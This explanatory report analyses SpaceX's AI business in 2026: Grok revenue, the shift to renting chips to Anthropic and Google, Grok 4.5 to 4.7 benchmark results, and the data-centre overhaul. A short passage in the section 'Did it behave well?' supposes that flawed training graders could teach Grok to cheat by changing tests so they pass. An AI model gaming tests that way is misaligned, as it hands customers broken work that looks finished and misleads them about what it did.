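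Very little of the AI division's second-quarter growth came from Grok. Of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue, $367 million came from advertising, essentially all on X. The other $2.19 billion came from what SpaceX calls AI solutions and infrastructure, including $1.6 billion from new contracts to rent out computing power.

About $600 million of revenue remains for Grok, subscriptions to X and everything else. If SpaceX earned no significant rent in the first quarter, the equivalent figure then was $475 million. So this combined revenue grew by roughly a quarter, while the division's total revenue tripled.

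Grok itself probably brought in much less than the full $600 million. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, counts 1.9 million people who paid for a Grok subscription, or 1.6% of those who used it. Assuming they paid an average of $30 a month, they would bring in about $170 million a quarter. Business customers would add to this, but Osmonbekov cites data from Ramp, which tracks companies' use of AI, showing that xAI's share of businesses was 3%, compared with 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

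Nearly all the rent may have come from one company. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for about $1.5 billion, or 19.5%, of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. It was probably Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

Third-quarter revenue is harder to break down by source. Solutions and infrastructure brought in $7.02 billion, and SpaceX credited new rental contracts, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but gave no figure for each. Anthropic's contract alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. The AI division's recovery is therefore weak evidence that the engineers had improved Grok. Engineers who helped to get data centres running may have contributed to the rental income.

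### What had investors been told?

SpaceX told investors that AI made up 93% of its total addressable market, meaning the yearly sales available if SpaceX won every customer it could conceivably serve. In its prospectus, the company estimated the whole market at $28.5 trillion and the AI portion at $26.5 trillion. Osmonbekov breaks the AI portion down into $22.7 trillion for business applications, $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising.

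The AI total is close to the annual output of the US economy. Businesses would have to make extraordinary changes in how they work to spend $22.7 trillion on AI applications, and SpaceX would still have to take those sales from stronger rivals. The prospectus also warned readers not to give such estimates too much weight.

Keith Snyder, an analyst at the Center for Financial Research and Analysis, told Osmonbekov he had "absolutely no idea" how SpaceX had arrived at its figure. SpaceX was then valued at about $2 trillion, which Snyder said he could approach only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI". He estimated that AI accounted for 71% of that value, which implies that the AI business was worth about $1.4 trillion. The merger in February had valued xAI at $250 billion.

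Two months later, Morgan Stanley valued the launch business and Starlink at $127 a share, which left $12, or about 9% of the share price, for consumer and business AI, according to Investing.com's *SpaceX shares soar 11% as Wall Street bets on Musk’s ’real-world’ AI* (2026). The bank had helped to sell SpaceX's shares in June, so its view that they were cheap deserves some caution. Both estimates give AI whatever value is left over, so neither measures what Grok was worth, and much of the large gap between them comes from the fall in the share price and each analyst's guess about Starlink.

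### What did the share price show?

SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading and kept rising for a time. In the week before Musk's post, they fell and briefly lost all their gains since the listing. Eastmoney attributed the fall to doubts about SpaceX's AI business and fears of a technology bubble. The shares rose again on Monday 29 June, and Eastmoney suggested the rise might be linked to the AI plans Musk had published over the weekend.

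Musk may well have helped, but one day's rise isn't enough to prove it. He had announced several things at once, so even if investors were reacting to his posts, the engineers may not have been the reason. Shares also often recover a little after a steep fall. Bob Lang, an options analyst cited by Eastmoney, saw the rise as a sign that investors still wanted good AI companies in general.

Economists try to separate such causes by working out how much of a move is unusual:

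unusual change = change in the share − b × change in the market

Here b measures how strongly the share normally follows the market. Researchers usually estimate b from months of prices, but SpaceX had traded for only about ten days. They also need to know how much the share moves on an ordinary day. If it often moves by 6%, a rise of 5% after a post means very little.

The recovery didn't last. By 4 August the shares had fallen roughly half from their June peak. They closed that day at $125.33, below the $135 offer price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*. SpaceX then reported higher revenue and a smaller loss than analysts had expected, but the shares fell 12%, according to Barchart. Investors were worried about spending on AI, and some early shareholders would soon be free to sell. On 12 August the shares rose 11% after Morgan Stanley's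 note and a promise from Musk about the next Grok. They also rose sharply after the third-quarter results in October, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*.

Shareholders had much more at stake in the AI plan than in the engineers' wages. SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares by October, so each one-dollar change in the share price changed the company's value by about $13.6 billion.

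### Was it a sensible use of the best people?

SpaceX was already spending so much on AI that even a small improvement could justify moving the engineers. It invested $15.8 billion in AI equipment and buildings in the second quarter. If the engineers got 1% more useful work out of them, that would be worth another $158 million of equipment, about 50 times the assumed cost of their time for the quarter. SpaceX would gain more than it lost unless their absence reduced Starlink's operating profit by more than about 9%. Investors had also bought the shares partly for the AI business, and would have had good reason to complain if SpaceX had left it to struggle.

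Critics could reply that even in a large market, a few more engineers might not win much business. Starlink was growing quickly and making money, while Grok had few paying customers and strong competitors. Taking people from Starship was even riskier, because the next Starlink satellites and Musk's planned data centres in orbit both need the rocket. A long delay to Starship would therefore hurt the AI business too.

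The calculation supports moving engineers to improve the data centres, because SpaceX could rent out the extra capacity even if Grok failed. The case for moving engineers to Grok itself is much weaker, because their work would make money only if a better model attracted customers, and by June there was little sign of that. Shareholders couldn't tell how many engineers did each kind of work.

### What could shareholders do about it?

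Shareholders who disliked the decision had almost no power to change it. SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. By 15 October there were about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares. The Class B shares made up 39% of the total but carried 87% of the votes:

10 × 5.33 ÷ (10 × 5.33 + 8.25) ≈ 0.87

Even if every Class A shareholder voted against Musk, they would have only 13% of the votes. SpaceX told investors before the listing that he would hold about 82%. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, and SpaceX can opt out of some of the stock exchange's governance rules because one person controls it.

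Shareholders rarely vote on where engineers work, even at companies without a controlling owner. At most large companies they can replace the directors if management keeps making poor decisions, but SpaceX's shareholders can't do that without Musk's support. They can still question executives, try to sue within the limits of Texas law, or sell their shares.

Shareholders who sell put some pressure on Musk, because a lower share price reduces his wealth, makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money by issuing shares, and makes its shares less attractive as pay for engineers. By early August the fall in SpaceX and Tesla shares had cut his fortune to $783 billion, from more than $1 trillion in June. Gerut reports that he couldn't sell any of his SpaceX shares before 2027.

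## Did Grok get better, and were these engineers the reason?

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, ten days after Musk credited the Starlink and Starship engineers with speeding up the company's AI work. It scored well above the previous Grok in outside tests, and in August its successor matched OpenAI's best model. The engineers may well have helped, but Grok had also gained a larger foundation model, newer chips, several AI specialists, and Cursor's staff and data, and any of these could explain much of the improvement.

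### Grok 4.5 against its rivals

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points more than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from many companies, combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Grok 4.5 came fourth, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It soon lost that place, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59, within two days and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57, on 16 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

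The most widely repeated coding figures come from SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The test descriptions draw on The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete complex jobs by typing commands | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
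| DeepSWE 1.0, each company's own harness | Fix real problems that programmers have reported | 62.0 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, one shared harness | The same kind of task | 53 | 59 | 67 | 70 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve harder software engineering problems | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |

Grok was one point behind Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a gap that could easily be chance, but nearly 16 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model". That was fair, since it beat Opus 4.8 in two of the four rows and lost in the other two, but Opus was no longer Anthropic's best model. Musk also called Grok "roughly comparable" to the older Opus 4.7, according to The Information.

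The harness, the software around the model, can make a large difference to DeepSWE results. Grok beat Opus 4.8 by about six points when each model ran in its own company's harness, but lost by six when the company DataCurve ran all the models in the same harness. The two versions of the test may differ in other ways, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. Still, some of Grok's coding ability probably came from its harness, Grok Build, and improving such software takes much less experience of training models.

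### Cheaper answers and more guesses

The figures for Grok's low token use also come from SpaceXAI's launch post. Grok averaged 15,954 output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, compared with 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At $6 per million output tokens for Grok and $25 for Opus, the output cost about 10 cents a task for Grok and $1.68 for Opus, excluding the cost of input. The comparison slightly favors Grok because the Opus figure is for its "max" setting, which lets the model reason for longest. Grok also solved fewer of the tasks, but it still used only about a quarter as many tokens per solved task.

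On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Grok 4.5 used about 14,000 output tokens per task, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI's figures imply a larger gap of 76%. On a separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build matched GPT-5.5 and came one point behind Fable 5. It cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5.

Grok 4.5 guessed more often than its predecessor. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but its "hallucination rate" rose from 25% to 54%. This doesn't mean that more than half of its answers were false. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer:

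wrong answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 would get 35 right and about 16 wrong, and decline 49. Grok 4.5 would get 52 right and 26 wrong, and decline 22. The new model is better for people who check its answers, but could be worse for people who don't.

### Grok 4.6 catches up

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treated the release as SpaceX's return to the top rank of AI companies.

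Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 by five points on the Artificial Analysis index. Their launch scores, 61 and 54, differ by seven points, but by August Grok 4.5's score had risen to 56, as TIMEWELL reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had also risen by two points. Artificial Analysis later rescaled the index, and its page for Grok 4.6 now shows a score of 31, so the drop from 61 does not mean that the model became worse.

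Grok's distance from the leading model is a better guide to its progress than its score alone, because a change to the index affects every model's score. Grok was about six points behind the leader in mid-July and two points behind in August.

Grok 4.6 made its clearest gains in long tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, its Elo rating was 1753, and Grok 4.5's had been 1543 at launch. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another:

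expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. With d = 210, evaluators would prefer Grok 4.6's work to Grok 4.5's about 77% of the time, provided the scale stayed the same between the two releases. On a test of customer service for a bank, Grok went from 33% to 50.7%.

As Grok improved, it also became more expensive to use. The price per token stayed the same, but the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index rose from $0.31 to $0.84. Grok 4.6 probably used more tokens per task, though changes to the index could explain some of the increase.

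Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three of the nine other benchmarks SpaceXAI used to compare them, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). That is consistent with Artificial Analysis's ranking of Grok 4.6 as slightly behind Anthropic's best model.

### Grok 4.7 and the rivals of December

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". He said it would launch around 12 September and have 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

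The model came out on 21 September, about nine days late. In its list of announcements, SpaceXSI (2026) called it the company's strongest model for programming and office work, and advertised it as twice as fast as similar models at half the price. These claims are more modest than Musk's. A company whose model had beaten every rival would normally advertise that before its price.

Grok 4.7 was still the newest language model on the company's list in early November. By December its main rivals, and the strongest models available to the public, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Even if Grok 4.7 had beaten every model available in August, as Musk predicted, it would still have had to surpass these newer ones. Grok had been within two points of the lead in August, but by December it was again behind the three leading companies' models.

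### Did SpaceX train a new model every month?

Musk promised a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026, which would mean six between July and December. TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* interpreted this as new foundation models, not improvements to existing ones.

| Release | Date | Foundation model | Trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | V9, 1.5 trillion parameters | Yes, but V9 was finished before the promise |
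| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | V9 again | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | Probably a newer model, 2.1 trillion parameters | Probably |

Grok 4.6 is the clearest example of the promise not being kept. TIMEWELL reports that it used the same V9 base as Grok 4.5 and that its improvements came from post-training. SpaceXSI itself says that it "builds on Grok 4.5".

Grok 4.7 probably did use a new base. In July, Musk said that a model with two trillion parameters would finish its initial training by the end of the month and would beat the 1.5-trillion model "in every way", according to BASENOR's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). The size and timing fit Grok 4.7. More post-training alone couldn't have turned V9 into a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, though engineers can sometimes enlarge an existing model instead of starting again.

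By early November, SpaceX had released at most two language models trained from scratch, and only one if Grok 4.5 doesn't count. But it released new versions almost monthly for one summer, with Grok 4.6 coming 35 days after Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 another 40 days later. In October it introduced a voice model, Grok Voice 3.0, but no new language model.

The plan was also hard to combine with Musk's wish for much larger models. He had discussed a target of about six trillion parameters for Grok 5, which he planned to release before the end of 2026, according to Anna (2026), in *What Is Grok 5?*. That is four times the size of V9. If SpaceX used four times as much training text as well, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

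4 × 4 = 16

times as much arithmetic, assuming the model used the same fraction of its parameters for each token. SpaceX would have to keep a large part of its chips on that one model for a long time, or accept that the monthly models would be smaller.

The broken promise mattered little to customers. Grok 4.6 improved by five points in five weeks without a new base model, and further post-training was probably the quicker way to make a better product. But the promise doesn't reliably indicate how fast SpaceX could train foundation models.

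### Did customers use it?

SpaceX made Grok much easier to get. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, added Grok 4.5 in late July and Grok 4.6 two days after its release. By 26 August, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Grok 4.6 to their business customers. This shows that large companies thought Grok was worth offering, but not how many of their customers chose it over Claude or ChatGPT.

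User counts would also need careful interpretation. SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.5 free for a limited time in Grok Build and Cursor, so the counts could include programmers who tried it for a week without paying as well as companies that pay for it all year.

Some programmers found a use for Grok 4.5. Osmani, an engineer who tested it, kept it for fast, cheap work where mistakes would matter less, and wanted SpaceXAI to publish more about safety before he trusted it more widely. This is only one engineer's opinion, but it fits the test results, which showed that Grok was good value for money and not yet the obvious choice for difficult work.

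Musk still thought the company was losing. He first addressed Cursor's staff on or around 15 August, just after the purchase of Cursor took effect. According to Gizmodo, which cites The Information, he told them that SpaceX and Tesla dominated their industries but his AI company had fallen behind, and that he wasn't used to losing. The Information relied on five unnamed insiders, and "he wasn't used to losing" may be the reporter's summary of what Musk said.

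Musk made the remark about three days after Grok 4.6 had almost caught the leaders on the Intelligence Index. He may have been thinking of customers, where Grok trailed by far more than it did in test scores, or trying to motivate the staff he had just gained in an acquisition. He had reason to sound confident to shareholders and worried to staff. But the remark fits the earlier evidence that Grok had few business customers, and a model nearly as good as the leaders' would take time to change that.

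### Did it behave well?

SpaceXAI published much less about Grok's behaviour than about its scores. In September it reported that the biology company LatchBio had found Grok 4.6 more reliable than any other leading system at detecting and refusing dangerous biological requests.

But a model that refuses dangerous requests may still work dishonestly on ordinary ones. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on hundreds of thousands of tasks, with automatic checks and other models as graders, and flaws in even a small share of those tasks could teach it to cheat. A coding agent that cheats by changing a test to make it pass leaves the customer with a broken program that looks finished. Finding the fault may then cost the customer more than the cheap tokens saved.

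### What made Grok 4.5 better?

The larger base model explains much of the gain over Grok 4.3, and SpaceX had finished training it well before Musk's post about the engineers. On 25 May, Musk announced that V9 had completed its training and the evaluations looked good, according to BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). V9 had three times as many parameters as V8. According to Coinlive, Musk also credited cleaner data and better training methods, and said the early results didn't yet include the extra training on data from Cursor.

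Grok's test results fit this explanation. Grok 4.5 remembered more facts and gave more confident wrong answers, which Artificial Analysis says is usual for larger models.

SpaceX had also designed V9 for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while V8 ran on the older Hopper chips. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* also describes this change. Better chips make it practical to train a larger model, regardless of who runs the data centre.

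The SpaceX managers who arrived in April could also have helped V9, but how much depends on when its training began. In the earlier invented example, a model of V9's size needed 52 days on 100,000 GPUs at 40% utilisation, so training would have begun in early April, around the time Monson took charge of data and Dueri of compute. At the 11% utilisation reported at xAI, it would have taken about 189 days and begun in November 2025. The real run used different chips, so neither date is an estimate of when V9 started. But if training was slow, someone else had chosen most of the data and set up the run before the SpaceX managers arrived.

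### Where the engineers could have helped most

The engineers' best chance to improve Grok 4.5 came after pre-training, during reinforcement learning, which involved the kind of problem they knew how to solve. Reinforcement learning was due to begin at the end of May and was still improving the model on 28 June, so people who joined in the spring were there for most of it.

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before it adjusts the model. If 99 coding agents finish in ten minutes and the last takes five hours, most of the GPUs sit idle for nearly five hours. SpaceXAI used asynchronous training, in which the model learns from finished attempts while others continue, so its agents could work for many hours without halting training across tens of thousands of GPUs.

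Much of this is data handling and fault recovery, which engineers from Starlink should do well. But asynchronous training creates a research problem. By the time a five-hour attempt ends, the training program may have changed the model many times, so the attempt shows what an older version did. If the model learns from too many outdated attempts, its training can become unstable. AI researchers would have to decide how old an attempt could be and still be used, and how much weight to give it.

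This makes a good case that SpaceX's engineers could have contributed, but it isn't evidence that they built the system. SpaceXAI's launch post names Cursor as a training partner and does not mention Starlink or Starship. Companies seldom list their own departments in such posts, so the omission means little, though Musk had praised the engineers ten days earlier.

### How much was Cursor?

Cursor has a better-documented claim to the improvement than the rocket engineers do. On launch day, Cursor wrote on X, "We've partnered with SpaceXAI to train Grok 4.5." It called the model its most powerful and the first it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

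Cursor's staff also had experience that the people from SpaceX lacked. They had already developed a coding model, Composer, and version 2.5 became available in Grok Build on 1 June. They knew which tasks programmers gave to an agent and how its attempts failed. After Grok's main training run, SpaceX added a large amount of Cursor's data to the model's training, with more to come.

Grok's gains outside coding are harder to credit to Cursor's data. Grok 4.5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis's test of customer service for a bank, and SpaceXAI reported that it came first on a test of legal work. Some of these gains may come from coding practice, since a model that learns to plan, use tools and check its work on software can do the same on other tasks. The larger base model would have helped with these tasks too.

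The AI specialists xAI hired in the spring are another possible cause. Chaplot, the head of pre-training, arrived in March, probably too late to plan much of V9. He and his team had more time to shape the base for Grok 4.7. Gupta's post-training group was in place for all the later stages of Grok 4.5, and its work would be very hard to separate from Cursor's.

### Would Grok have improved anyway?

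Other AI companies were improving just as quickly without rocket engineers. In early June, only two companies had a model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July, six did, including Meta and Moonshot AI. Grok 4.5's 16-point jump looks less remarkable beside that progress. SpaceX also had more chips than most companies trying to catch up.

xAI had also come close to the leaders before. Semafor argues that Musk had nearly caught up by 2025, then lost focus and realised too late that his model needed a product through which agents could work. If so, part of the improvement in 2026 was a recovery of ground that xAI had once held with its own researchers. This weakens the case that the SpaceX engineers were essential, although many of those researchers had left by then and somebody had to do their work.

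Grok 4.6 is the best test of what happened after Musk's post because it kept the same base as Grok 4.5, so a larger model can't explain its five extra points. The company credited engineering data, more reinforcement learning and a longer period of supplementary training, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. The company also made AI-generated examples to improve the model's reasoning, and used Grok 4.5 to help with the stage in which the model learns from sample answers.

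SpaceX's engineers could have kept the longer run going, built tasks for reinforcement learning or supplied the engineering data, which SpaceXAI called "high-quality" without saying whose it was. Musk announced the plan to train Grok on all of SpaceX's information only the day before Grok 4.6 came out, so any SpaceX material in this model must have come from an earlier and probably smaller collection. Cursor's people were also working on Grok throughout the same weeks.

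### What would settle the question?

SpaceX could answer much of this question from its own records. Comparing utilisation of the same chips before and after the engineers arrived would show whether they made training more efficient. If utilisation rose from 11% to 30% on unchanged machines running a similar model, the engineers would deserve a good deal of credit.

To measure the effect of Cursor's data, researchers could train two copies of V9 in the same way, give only one of them the data, and compare their scores. This would be expensive with the full model, but they could get a rough estimate from a smaller version. They could also run the same version of Grok in the old and new editions of Grok Build, to separate improvements in the tools from improvements in the model.

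The engineers' contribution would be hardest to isolate because SpaceX changed so many things at once. Records of who wrote which parts of the training software would help, especially if some teams received people from Starlink or Starship while similar teams did not. Even then, Musk might have sent the best engineers to the teams with the worst problems. Those teams could improve a lot because they had started so badly, or could still look weak despite the engineers' excellent work.

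SpaceX published none of this, and it released Grok 4.6 without a model card, the document in which an AI company usually describes how it tested a model and what risks it found. Forkast notes that this was the second release in a row without one. A model card might have described the data and training in enough detail to rule out some of the other explanations, though it would not have named the engineers.

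## What became of the effort by December 2026?

From August to December 2026, SpaceX moved many more of its own engineers into AI, most visibly into the data centres. Its contracts to rent chips to Anthropic and Google grew until the rent far exceeded what Grok earned. Musk began to ask his AI staff whether their work justified the chips it used.

### Rocket engineers in the data centres

Musk expected data centres to be easy for people from SpaceX. He had already called them a trivial problem next to rocketry, and he likened the work to the New York Yankees, a professional baseball team, playing a children's Little League team.

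Musk replaced several of the people building the data centres with executives from the rocket and Starlink businesses, after what The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, called "some civil engineering concerns". Shopifreaks' *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives* (2026), a summary of that report published on 3 September, adds that the sites in Tennessee and Mississippi had run for months without backup power or cooling after a rushed build, which made outages more likely.

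xAI was famous for building quickly, and backup equipment is tempting to leave out of a fast build because the site works without it on opening day. The cost comes later. Suppose a building needs ten cooling units, and each works 99% of the time (invented figures). If the units fail independently, the share of the time when all ten are working is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

so the building is short of cooling for about 69 hours in a 30-day month. With an eleventh unit as a spare, it has enough cooling whenever at least ten of the eleven work:

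0.99¹¹ + 11 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.995

It is then short for less than four hours a month. The spare doesn't help if a power cut stops all eleven units at once, so the site needs backup power too.

SpaceX's engineers know this kind of calculation well. Falcon 9 has nine engines on its first stage and can usually still reach orbit if one fails. Shopifreaks names two newcomers, both with suitable experience. Wesley Salandro had been vice president of production for Falcon and for Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts. Logan McConnell came from Starbase, the site in Texas where SpaceX builds and launches Starship. Both could recognize that a building lacked backup cooling without knowing how a language model learns.

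The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* contrasts the new team's approach with Musk's "move fast" philosophy. The team wanted to redesign parts of the data center build-out and make construction stricter, which might slow the expansion. More than 300 SpaceX engineers had joined by then, far more than the "dozens" of June. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI full-time, or whether they included the people Musk had praised in June.

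In 2018 Musk had sent rocket engineers to Starlink because he thought its managers tested too much, and the engineers launched sooner. In 2026 rocket engineers found that the AI business had been too hasty. So "aerospace methods" can mean either less testing or more caution. SpaceX can lose a few cheap satellites from a batch of 60, but a capsule with people inside has to work every time. A data centre falls between the two. It can lose individual chips every day without much harm, but a power or cooling failure can stop all of them.

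Musk could reasonably argue that building fast was still the right choice. Google's contract, for example, pays SpaceX about $30 million a day. If adding backup equipment delayed a site of that size by a month, SpaceX would lose as much rent as from 30 days of complete outage. A site without backup would have to fail very often over a contract of nearly three years to lose that much.

But the calculation leaves out several costs of an outage. Overheating can damage chips, and adding cooling to a running data centre is harder than installing it at the start. Customers may also leave an unreliable supplier. A training run can restart from its last saved state after a power cut, but a company that uses rented chips to answer its customers' questions has to find other chips immediately or stop answering. Backup therefore became more valuable once SpaceX was renting chips to other companies.

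This second transfer suited the engineers' skills better than working on Grok did. It also gives some support to Musk's view that people from SpaceX could improve the data centres, since they apparently recognised a weakness that the previous leaders had accepted, but not to his view that the work was easy. A slower schedule isn't evidence that the repairs succeeded. Establishing that would require comparing outages before and after the redesign.

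### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

Musk was at first reluctant to rent out computing power. By the summer he had changed his mind, and the AI division was also discussing a lease with Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

SpaceX signed its first contract with Anthropic on 3 May and its contract with Google on 5 June, a week before its shares began trading. The Anthropic contract was originally worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The two companies enlarged it several times up to October. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in the prospectus for its own stock market listing, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). This Chinese article also summarises a New York Times report of 23 November.

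| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly payment | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| When full payments start | After delivery of all the chips, expected in December 2026 | October 2026 |
| End of contract | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if the contract runs to the end | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30.4 billion |
| Early exit for either side | 90 days' notice, once fixed terms end in January and March 2027 | 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |

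The Google figures come from SpaceX's filing, which *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) quotes at length. Some summaries of the New York Times report, including *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), put Google's payment at roughly $800 million a month. One possible reason for the difference is that SpaceX may have delivered fewer GPUs than planned. The contract required about 110,000 by 30 September, with a month's grace, and if SpaceX fell short, Google could cancel or take fewer chips and pay proportionally less. A payment of $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs. But this is only a guess, and the newspaper may have used a different estimate.

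The delivery deadline made the data centre overhaul awkward. The new leaders arrived around the beginning of September, when SpaceX had only weeks to provide Google's chips. They had to make the sites more reliable while still meeting the deadline, because missing it could lose the company its second-largest known rental contract.

The business was less secure than the totals in the table suggest, because both customers could end their contracts early. If Google gave notice on 1 January, it would stop paying around the end of March, after six months at $920 million a month, or about $5.5 billion. If Anthropic gave notice when the last fixed term ended in March, it would stop by the end of June. Its payments from December would total about $22 billion, at $3.1 billion a month for seven months, and less if it could leave some of the contracts sooner. Together the two customers had therefore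 committed to roughly $27 billion, while the full contracts, including what Anthropic had already paid, came to about $151 billion.

SpaceX was making much longer commitments. In November it announced a $74 billion investment in data centres in Arizona and Texas, 凤凰网 reports. It could stop some of that work if its customers left, but a half-finished data centre is hard to sell and chips lose value quickly. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, thinks the short exit clause could undo the whole strategy.

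SpaceX also has reason to worry that Google will leave. A Google spokesperson called the contract a "short-term, timely agreement" for "bridge capacity" while demand for the company's AI agents was higher than expected, according to CGTN (2026). Google designs its own AI chips and builds its own data centres, so it may need SpaceX's capacity only until it has enough of its own. Anthropic has less infrastructure and may find it harder to leave.

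Musk was more optimistic in late November, when he said that Google wanted more computing power from SpaceX (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). He may well be right, since AI companies were short of chips throughout the year. But as the seller he had an interest in saying so, and his investors could not count on the money unless Google signed a longer contract.

The exit clause also protects SpaceX, which can give 90 days' notice and take the chips back for Grok. If Musk thought his researchers could make good use of them by the middle of 2027, a short contract would suit him better than one that tied the chips up until 2029. But taking them back would mean giving up a very large income.

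### Was rental more than half of SpaceX's revenue?

Several retellings of the New York Times report, including Udinmwen's, state that SpaceX was by then earning over half its revenue from renting out chips. 凤凰网 attributes that share to the whole AI division, which also sells advertising, Cursor, and subscriptions to Grok and X.

SpaceX's results support the second version. Total revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion, according to Boucher, and the AI division brought in about 52% of it. Rental was less than half of total revenue, because the largest category that could include it, AI solutions and infrastructure, was only 48% and also contained Grok and Cursor. If Anthropic paid the full rate under its original contract, rental made up at least 26%.

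Rental was likely to pass half of SpaceX's revenue soon, though. At their full monthly rates, the two contracts bring in about $12.1 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level, rental will make up at least 53% of the total in early 2027. The retellings' claim, although wrong so far, may therefore become true in 2027.

SpaceX would then depend heavily on two companies that compete with Grok. EconoTimes reports that the analyst Craig Moffett thought the data centres would need customers outside the technology industry. If AI companies built enough capacity of their own, or investors became less willing to fund them, Anthropic and Google could need fewer rented chips at the same time.

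### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

The New York Times reported that Musk had told employees that SpaceX was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI, and that it would earn more by renting chips to its rivals than by keeping all its chips for its own products. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter and internal messages it had seen.

The messages show that in August Musk briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of the AI division's engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also shared figures on how far the company trailed its rivals, called wasting GPUs a betrayal of the team, and threatened to fire people for it.

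A chat name is weak evidence of strategy, especially from someone who jokes as much as Musk. He may have wanted to embarrass the engineers into working harder. But he gave Cursor's staff much the same message in August, as the full headline of The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* indicates. By then, SpaceX was renting out a lot of computing power. The joke also came in the month when Grok 4.6 almost caught the leading models in tests, so Musk evidently didn't think a high score was enough.

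According to Faisal's summary of the newspaper's report, Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. SpaceX's AI division was already renting out chips.

The two rental contracts indicate the standard Grok had to meet. Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month for each GPU, while Anthropic's original contract came to about $3,800. Google's price was probably higher because its chips were newer, since Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, which had a mix of old and new chips.

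revenue per GPU = monthly income ÷ number of GPUs in use

A rough estimate from subscriber numbers puts Grok's subscription revenue at $170 million a quarter. If that is right, SpaceX could earn the same by renting about 15,000 GPUs to Anthropic at the lower price. Training Grok and serving its users almost certainly takes more GPUs than that. Sales to businesses would add revenue, but they would have to be many times larger than the subscriptions to justify a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

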